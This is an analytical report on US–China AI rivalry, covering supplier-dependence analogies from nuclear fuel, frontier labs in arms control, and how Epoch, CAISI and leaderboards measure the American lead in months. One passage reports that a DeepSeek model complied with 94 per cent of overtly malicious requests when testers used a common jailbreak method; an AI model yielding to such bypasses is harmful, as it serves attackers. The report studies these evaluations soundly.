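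Their main worry would be that the supplier could cut them off, as happened to India with nuclear fuel. The United States had agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station, but a 1978 American law required safeguards on all of India's nuclear plants. India refused, and the American deliveries ended. To reassure other buyers, the IAEA has since set up a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that a country can draw on if its supplier stops deliveries for political reasons.

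A downloaded model is in one way a better reserve than fuel, because running it doesn't use it up. But the reserve will fall behind the frontier unless someone publishes a better model.

Published weights also defeat the purpose of the bargain. Ordinary reactor fuel can't explode, so a supplier can share it without giving away a weapon, but a supplier that shares a model's weights gives away any dangerous capabilities it has. Renting out access avoids this, but it lets the supplier cut the customer off. An AI bargain would need terms that make states willing to accept rented access and keep the supplier from exploiting their dependence. The American and Chinese offers don't solve this problem.

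### Companies as holders of the capability

Nuclear weapons have always belonged to governments. DuPont and General Electric ran plutonium plants for the US government in the 1940s, but neither company could decide who got the plutonium. AI companies own their models and decide when to release them, who may use them and whether to publish the weights.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that arms control has to include frontier AI laboratories, which they describe as "powerful actors" that can change global security faster than governments can write rules. They use "anticipatory arms control" to mean agreeing on restraint before a technology has taken a military form or become difficult to restrict. They focus on how AI could affect nuclear and biological weapons and don't propose limits on frontier AI as such.

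Shaw and colleagues' research centre brought more than 100 experts from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies to Pacific Grove, California, in April 2026. The organisers later published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help to anticipate risks. Shaw and colleagues say that several states and leading AI companies support continuing the process, but don't name them. A second conference is due in April 2027.

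The organisers took the name "Asilomar process" from a 1975 conference at the same place, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different species. The US government soon turned the biologists' recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and most of the scientists depended on that funding. The precedent is less encouraging for AI because AI companies get most of their money from customers and investors. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the market rewards speed, and they report that many companies and investors don't yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

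A company that holds back a dangerous model loses sales, and if a competitor publishes a similar model six months later, the public gets only six months of protection. The company therefore has a reason to want rules that bind its competitors too. Anthropic has called on its competitors to join it in a form of AI arms control, according to Goldstein (2026) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such rules could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, so smaller developers could make the same complaint about them that India made about the NPT. Shaw and colleagues likewise think their own process would lack legitimacy if powerful Western states and the richest companies dominated it.

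In 2004, after the exposure of the Khan network, a private supplier of nuclear technology, the UN Security Council required every state to pass laws against helping private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. A similar rule for AI would depend mainly on the United States and China, where almost all the frontier companies are. Shaw and colleagues doubt that governments will regain their primacy over technologies with both civilian and military uses, and they want companies involved early so that the rules are technically sound. But a company's management can abandon its promises, so governments would still have to write the important ones into law. Washington and Beijing would each want to know that the other was enforcing those laws.

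## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

Analysts estimate the American lead over China from models' release dates and their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They combine the benchmarks into one scale, find an American and a Chinese model at about the same level, and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI and CAISI both use this method, with different benchmarks and slightly different mathematics. News reports often give the percentage difference between two leaderboard scores instead, which does not measure the lead in time.

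### How Epoch combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. When it is new, every model may score near zero, and a few years later the best models all score near 100 per cent. At either extreme, the scores don't show which models are better. Testers also run different models on different benchmarks, so many scores are missing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses both problems by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. It uses a method adapted from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper the index is based on, assumes nothing about how capability depends on training compute, so the scores come only from benchmark results.

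Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model with a capability of 140 should score 39 per cent and a model at 150 should score 59 per cent. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25 and 72 per cent. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level much better, but it tells Epoch less about models far above or below.

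A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the scores. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. An online essay, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain need not represent the same gain in ability at both ends of the scale.

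### Reading a lag off the scores

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American by this index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

One way to read off such a lag is to take an American model's score and wait for the first Chinese model to equal it. DeepSeek-R1, which came out on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 12 September 2024, a score of 136.6. DeepSeek therefore matched o1-mini after a little over four months, which is close to the minimum. (The two scores come from different editions of the index, which vary slightly.)

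Several later matches took longer. These come from the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026:

| American model | Score | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Score | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Max | 151.6 and 150.2 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |
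| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | None by late May 2026 | – | – | More than 6 |

Small differences in score can change the measured lag a good deal. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9, less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5. If it had scored slightly higher, the second lag would be 8.0 months.

An average of completed matches leaves out any lag that hasn't ended yet, such as the one in the last row. In December 2025 no Chinese model in Epoch's table had matched o3, which was then eight months old. Such averages can therefore make the lead look shorter than it is, especially just after the leader has pulled ahead.

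### Why eight points can be four months or seven

In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson 2026) updated Epoch's October 2025 estimate that open-weight models lagged closed ones by three months. Since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because the best open models in those months were Chinese and the best closed ones were American.

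The two halves of the result don't seem to fit. Epoch also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

and at 15 points a year they take 6.4 months. Epoch itself compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the disagreement comes from whether the lag is measured by matching releases or by fitting a trend line. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, which is 7.8 points higher. At 14 points a year, that gap equals a lag of 6.6 months.

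Matching releases instead means finding the first American model that scored at least 151.6, Kimi K2.6's score. That was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months before Kimi K2.6 and scored 153.5. A line that rises by 14 points a year and passes through Gemini 3 Pro would have reached Kimi's score about 1.6 months earlier, in early October 2025. Dividing by the trend includes those 1.6 months in the lag, while matching releases leaves them out because no American company had released a model with that score by then.

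Matching can also overestimate the lag. Kimi K2.6 overtook GPT-5, which was 8.4 months older. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that counting from the next American model above the Chinese one underestimates the lag, while counting from the next one below overestimates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This avoids rounding the lag up or down, but the result depends on the shape of the line, and a smooth line can hide a real change of pace.

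The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it was 6.0 points behind the best American model, or about five months at 14 points a year. By 5 March, new American models had widened the gap to 9.5 points, or about eight months. Epoch's average of 8 points includes the weeks when Chinese developers released nothing better, while matching a Chinese release to an American one counts only the time up to the Chinese release.

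These effects explain why matching can give a shorter lag than the trend does, but they don't fully account for a lag as short as four months. Counting from the next-higher-scoring American model gives 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 and 5.0 for Kimi K2.6. Epoch may also treat near-ties as matches, which would shorten the average and would be reasonable given the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, though much of that uncertainty may affect American models in the same way.

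Epoch's newest comparison puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026. The comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't show whether the average lag is still seven months. Anthropic has also released a stronger model since then, Claude Fable 5.2. The lag could grow to nine months because of the new chip rules and the measures against distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

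### CAISI's version

CAISI also uses item response theory but applies it to single tasks. Each task has its own difficulty, and all tasks have the same slope. On the scale that CAISI uses for its charts, the probability that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a is the model's ability and b the task's difficulty. The odds of success are the probability of solving the task divided by the probability of failing it:

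P / (1 − P) = 10^((a − b)/400)

A gain of 400 points in a model's ability multiplies its odds of success on every task by ten, so a gain of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. A 200-point gain would therefore raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50 to 76 per cent, or from 10 to 26 per cent.

CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro and published the results on 1 May. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. On the longer tasks, it also limited how much text the models could process and gave them the same supporting software, so that no model could score higher just by processing more text or using better software.

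| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Solve hard science problems | 79% | 74% |
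| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Three mathematics tests | Solve competition problems | 96–100% | 96–97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly equalled GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind in hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time.

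CAISI converts scores into months by plotting them against release dates and fitting a straight line through each country's best models. It found the Chinese line was about eight months behind the American one. Matching models with similar performance gave the same estimate, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, its model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench, which is not public. Both are good reasons to give CAISI's result more weight than DeepSeek's.

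CAISI had tested Chinese models before, but without stating a lag in months. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, published the first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its protections, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. An estimate of the lag in capability doesn't measure such differences in security.

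In December, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5. On one mathematics test it beat GPT-5 by 93.1 per cent to 91.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed much the same pattern five months later, so the overall lag depends heavily on how much weight the testers give to each field.

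### GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2. CAISI didn't state a lag, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, which implies a lag of about six months. In cyber skills alone, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of just over four months, within the British institute's range of four to seven months.

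Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on that benchmark, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Mythos Preview. It was close to all of these models in science and mathematics. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

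The May estimate of an eight-month Chinese lag and the July estimate of six months relied on different methods and tests, so the difference between them doesn't show that the lag shrank. The May estimate came from trend lines as well as from matching releases, while the July estimate came only from matching two releases. In July, CAISI also left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

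### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and placed above Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers. Opus 4.8 was only 49 days older than Kimi K3. Both rankings came from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one.

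A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the joint cyber test in which Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models. The test's browser cases make up ExploitBench, which also gives partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading its memory. With partial credit included, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2.

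Kimi K3 was therefore clearly better than the best previous open-weight model, released a month earlier. But four closed models had completed the whole network attack in earlier tests, and the two best succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, compared with one for Kimi K3.

UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate the lag in months, and their evaluation would not support a precise estimate. They could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, so they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. Results also vary a little between runs. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in this evaluation, but CAISI had given it 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier.

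From early results, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score on ECI, a measure of general ability, at 155.5. Matching that score with the nearest American models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and using trend lines gave 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, matching gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, and trend lines gave 2.9 months. Estimates for the same model in the same week therefore ranged from about one month to six, depending on the index and method used.

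All these figures measure how long ago the American frontier was at Kimi K3's current level. Another measure is how long a Chinese model will take to reach today's American frontier. scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. This projection is much less certain than the other figures because it depends on estimated scores for both models and on Chinese progress continuing at its past rate. But a government needs such a projection if it wants to know how long it will have a capability to itself.

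### Percentages from leaderboards

Stanford's AI Index reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the two scores behind it: 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance called Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. The difference is 39 points, and

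39 / 1,464 ≈ 2.7%

Arena's scores resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. They predict how often one model will beat another, by the same kind of formula that CAISI uses for models and tasks:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

If people had to choose between the two models' answers, they would be expected to prefer the American model's about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage, but 2.7 per cent is not a meaningful measure of it.

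Only the difference between two Elo scores is meaningful, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, its predictions would stay the same, but the percentage gap would become 39 divided by 464, or 8.4 per cent. If it added 1,000, the percentage gap would be 1.6 per cent.

The win rate doesn't show the lag in months either. Converting 39 points into months requires knowing how fast the best Arena score rises. The lag would be about nine months if the score rose by 50 points a year, and about three if it rose by 150. The Next Web compares the 2.7 per cent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but describes the older gap as a difference in scores on several benchmarks. If that description is right, the two figures use different units, and subtracting one from the other doesn't measure how much China has caught up.

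In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the data company Bloomberg, reported a gap of 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May. The figure comes from LiveBench, a leaderboard that scores models out of 100. Stanford used a different leaderboard, so this is not an update of its figure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's highest-ranked model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

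Zero has a meaning on LiveBench, so this percentage makes more sense than Stanford's. But it shrinks as both models approach 100, even if one still makes many more mistakes. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so one could equally say the Chinese model lost 14 per cent more points. A month later, according to Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28 per cent. New American models and a change in the index's method had widened that gap, but most of the difference between LiveBench's 3 per cent and this 28 per cent probably comes from using a different scale.

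### The estimates by date

The table lists the main estimates in order. Where a source compared models but gave no lag, the months come from the release dates.

| Date | Method | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch's index | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Arena scores, from Stanford's AI Index | Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview and Opus 4.6 | 2.7%, or a 56% win rate for Opus 4.6 |
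| May 2026 | CAISI's trend lines | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch's index | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| July 2026 | CAISI's scores, matched by release date | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01's estimate of Epoch's index | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | 4.4 to 5.3 months by matching, 6.1 by trend lines |
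| July 2026 | Joint UK–US cyber tests | Kimi K3 and the best American models | Far behind; no lag in months |
| October 2026 | LiveBench scores, from Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best-placed model | 3% |
| November 2026 | Epoch's comparison, reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

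## Why estimates of the lead disagree

In 2026, officials, newspapers and analysts estimated the American lead at anywhere from a few weeks to nine months. They often measured different things, and several had a policy or a product to defend.

### Who claimed what in 2026

On 14 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American AI was three to six months ahead of China's, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). He was dismissing a suggestion that China was quickly catching up, and he praised Mythos for keeping America ahead. Bessent calls himself "one of the point people on our AI policy" in Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, so he was partly judging his own government's work.

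In June David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead over China at six to nine months and added that "every month counts". He was arguing against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would vet models as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Such an agency could slow the kind of companies he invests in. A year earlier, while still in office, he had put the lead at three to six months and used that figure to warn against strict regulation too. The White House then explained that the figure covered only models, because Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

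In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the US lead was 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and tends to publicise the country's progress, but the estimate comes from a firm that sells research to investors. The article also quotes Chinese experts on their country's weaknesses in chips, difficult reasoning and original research.

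One of those it interviewed, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months, compared with two to three years before DeepSeek emerged. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, describes a steeper fall, from three years in late 2022 to a few weeks in July 2026. "A few weeks" has some basis, since scaling01's lowest estimate for Kimi K3 was 1.2 months. The starting gaps of two to three years are harder to believe, because the largest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months. Both accounts therefore probably exaggerate how much ground China has made up.

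The figure of up to nine months, which Tom's Hardware published in November, is a forecast. The site started from a September estimate by Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It then adjusted that estimate for the latest American countermeasures. The site has no obvious stake in the result beyond attracting readers, but it gives no calculation for the nine-month figure.

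Other claims contained no usable number. In *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, Tuquero (2026) rated the claim in the title, which Trump had made repeatedly in January, half true. Jensen Huang had said in September 2025, when Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips in China, that China was "nanoseconds" behind. The same article quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who put the gap at six months, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who said a Chinese company usually needs six to 18 months to match the best new American model.

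### Models that nobody outside has seen

Epoch dates each model by its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk argues that release dates understate the lead. The correction depends on the difference between the two delays:

lead inside the labs = lead by release dates + American delay − Chinese delay

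If American companies wait three months to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait one, a seven-month lead measured by release dates is really nine months. The lead needs no correction if both wait three months. A ChinaTalk article adds two months, based on its author's personal estimate. Outsiders rarely know when a company finished training a model, and if a Chinese laboratory kept a strong model secret, the true lead would be shorter than release dates suggest.

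Both dates are useful. A hospital worried about attackers using downloaded models needs to know when those models come out, while a government worried about which country will first use AI to build better AI needs to know what the laboratories already have.

### Private tests, and CAISI as the tester

Developers can train a model on published test questions, or very similar ones, which inflates its scores. Private questions prevent this, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind relied partly on PortBench, which is private. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI, as part of the US government, "likely has its own political agenda". It also points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows it fairly steady.

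The secrecy matters less because DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by similar margins on CAISI's PortBench (34 percentage points) and on ARC-AGI-2 (33 points), which comes from an independent foundation. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is also close to Epoch's average of seven months. The claim that the gap is widening has weaker support. It depends on the slope of a line through a few Chinese models, and CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 two months later implied a lag of about six months.

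Political bias could push estimates of the lead in either direction. An administration might prefer a large estimate to claim credit for American success, or a small one to win public support for data centres.

A more serious worry is whether CAISI can decide independently what to publish. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about turmoil at the agency. The administration had removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna cited press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models, and that the agency had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda, although Trump had directed it in his AI plan to study them.

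Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and his letter doesn't allege that anyone changed a score. But if officials can hold back reports, the published ones may be unrepresentative even if every number in them is right. Britain took part in the tests of Kimi K3, which gives that result some protection, but no foreign partner worked on the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### One lead or several

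According to China Daily's report on Stanford's AI Index, American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, but an American model has led Epoch's index throughout. Stanford used people's votes on Arena, while Epoch combines the results of graded tests. A model can write answers that people like and still fail at long or technical work. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and the use of tools.

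Analysts disagree even about programming. According to ChinaTalk, it is the area where China is closest to the United States, while Gradient Flow, a newsletter on AI, says the American advantage in coding agents is large and shows no sign of shrinking. Both could be right, because in CAISI's results DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 at fixing faults in existing software but far behind at rewriting whole programs. An index that includes more tests of rewriting whole programs will show a longer lag.

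Estimates of the lead can also shift when an index changes its tests. Artificial Analysis recently altered its method, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. American releases moved the rankings more than the new method did. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was third on that index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

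### Getting the best out of a model

A developer tests its own model with the prompts, software and processing time that suit it best. Outside testers have less time and often test every model under the same conditions. Using the same conditions is fairer, but it can penalise a model built for different software. GLM-5.2, for example, did worse in mathematics without Zhipu's special prompt.

Epoch's formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose better prompting raises a model's score on a benchmark from 50 to 55 per cent. The model's estimated capability then rises by

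ln(0.55 / 0.45) / s ≈ 0.20 / s

where s is the benchmark's slope. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, that is about one point. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it is 2.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same improvement across every benchmark would shorten the measured lag by between 0.8 and 2.2 months. Different levels of effort can therefore explain a disagreement of a month or two, but hardly one between three months and nine.

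Commentators sometimes credit a test with an estimate of the lead that it didn't give. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the joint American and British assessment had put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber skills, but the assessment gave no lag in months. Six months is a reasonable estimate from its scores, given AISI's results for earlier open-weight models, but it has less authority than McGuire's wording suggests.

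### Price and use

Some people who say China is catching up are judging by something other than the best model. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage, and China as betting that wide use and AI built into physical systems will count for more. Chan likewise points to Chinese programmes for using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government. Rogelberg (2026) reports that China leads in patents, publications and robot installations.

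Low prices make a small lag easier for customers to accept. Axios put the price of Kimi K3 at 40 per cent below its rivals'. According to The Decoder, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. The Decoder also reports that the American programming company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one.

Usage figures are less reliable than the test scores. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent in 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. The later figure covers only the most-used models, so the two percentages may have different bases. OpenRouter's figures also exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Consumer use looks very different. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports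 that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, published in April 2025, Lennart Heim, who then led research on compute at RAND, raised another objection to comparing the best models. Benchmarks don't show how many copies of a model a country can run. He compared compute to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but in smaller numbers. He expected China to match American models that year and thought its shortage of chips would matter more. By Epoch's measure China never matched them, but his objection to relying on benchmarks still holds.

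### How much of the lead distillation takes back

The Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to explain the lead instead of only measuring it. As ChinaTalk describes it, IFP's calculation starts from the American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage in compute. Given how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch observes.

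The second step converts a ratio of compute into time. If developers' effective compute (the compute they use, multiplied by the gains from better methods) grows by a factor G each year, then a laboratory with 1/R of the leader's compute and the same methods is behind by

lag in months = 12 × ln R / ln G

Training compute has doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 4 a year. Better methods have added a factor of about 3 a year, so G, the combined yearly growth, is about 12. If R, the American advantage, is 16, the lag is 13.4 months, very close to IFP's figure. Halving the advantage to 8 would cut the lag to ten months.

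Each step needs assumptions. The conversion depends on both sides spending a similar share of their compute on training and on past growth continuing. The estimate for distillation relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that distillation works well for a small model learning from a stronger one in the same company, but not how much a model near the frontier gains from a competitor that hides its reasoning.

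The last step also doesn't separate distillation from other things that help Chinese companies. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months from limited public information. Chinese companies could recover some of the 6.5 months in the same way, without querying Claude. ChinaTalk's author thinks the total benefit of following the leader, including cheaper training data and leaks, is somewhat larger than 6.5 months.

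Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. This agrees with IFP but is weak confirmation, because Khan was a fellow there as recently as January. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, argues that such a steady lag of a few months is a sign of distillation, but a stable ratio of compute would also produce a steady lag. War on the Rocks, which also considers distillation important, says that measuring its exact share would be "a complex exercise".

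A common objection is that Chinese companies get more from each chip. DeepSeek claimed in early 2025 to have trained its model for $6 million when American companies were spending tens of millions, though that sum covered only the final training run. Chinese methods would have to be about four times as efficient as American ones to explain the whole 6.5 months without distillation, because a fourfold gain would close half of a sixteenfold gap on the scale IFP uses.

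ChinaTalk's reply draws on Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason why laboratories with less compute would discover better methods faster. American laboratories can run more experiments and adopt whatever the Chinese publish, so a lasting fourfold Chinese advantage is implausible. A twofold advantage is easier to imagine and would account for about three of the 6.5 months. IFP's figure is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of distillation alone, and a fair estimate of everything Chinese companies gain by coming second.

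### Does fear matter more than measurement?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December 2026 that test results have little effect on how threatened Americans feel. People in Washington told her that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but none could say how big. She thinks they rely instead on six beliefs about Chinese strengths: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open models and wide adoption. In her view, people who hold these beliefs wrongly treat "ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities, and examples as the whole landscape".

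Her case on electricity is strong. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is of little use to a company that can't get chips. On data, she notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. Developers also now put much more of their compute into later training, for which raw text is less useful. Later training's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 5 per cent in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55 per cent in late 2026.

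Qian is less convincing on talent. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at such institutions in 2025. But this leaves out people who never left China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top graduates stay there to work. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, but it could just as well be a reason for concern that such a small company stays within months of the frontier.

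Most estimates have stayed close to the measurements, which we would not expect if fear drove them. Bessent, Sacks and Hassabis all gave numbers within or just below Epoch's range of four to 14 months. Her argument better explains what people conclude from the numbers. Sacks opposed regulation when he put the lead at three to six months and again when he put it at six to nine. Avcioglu's (2026) *US can hold AI talks with China* reports that Bessent said in May that Washington could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead". Two weeks later he said China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. In September he warned there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests he was aiming this warning at Americans who object to data centres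 near their homes.

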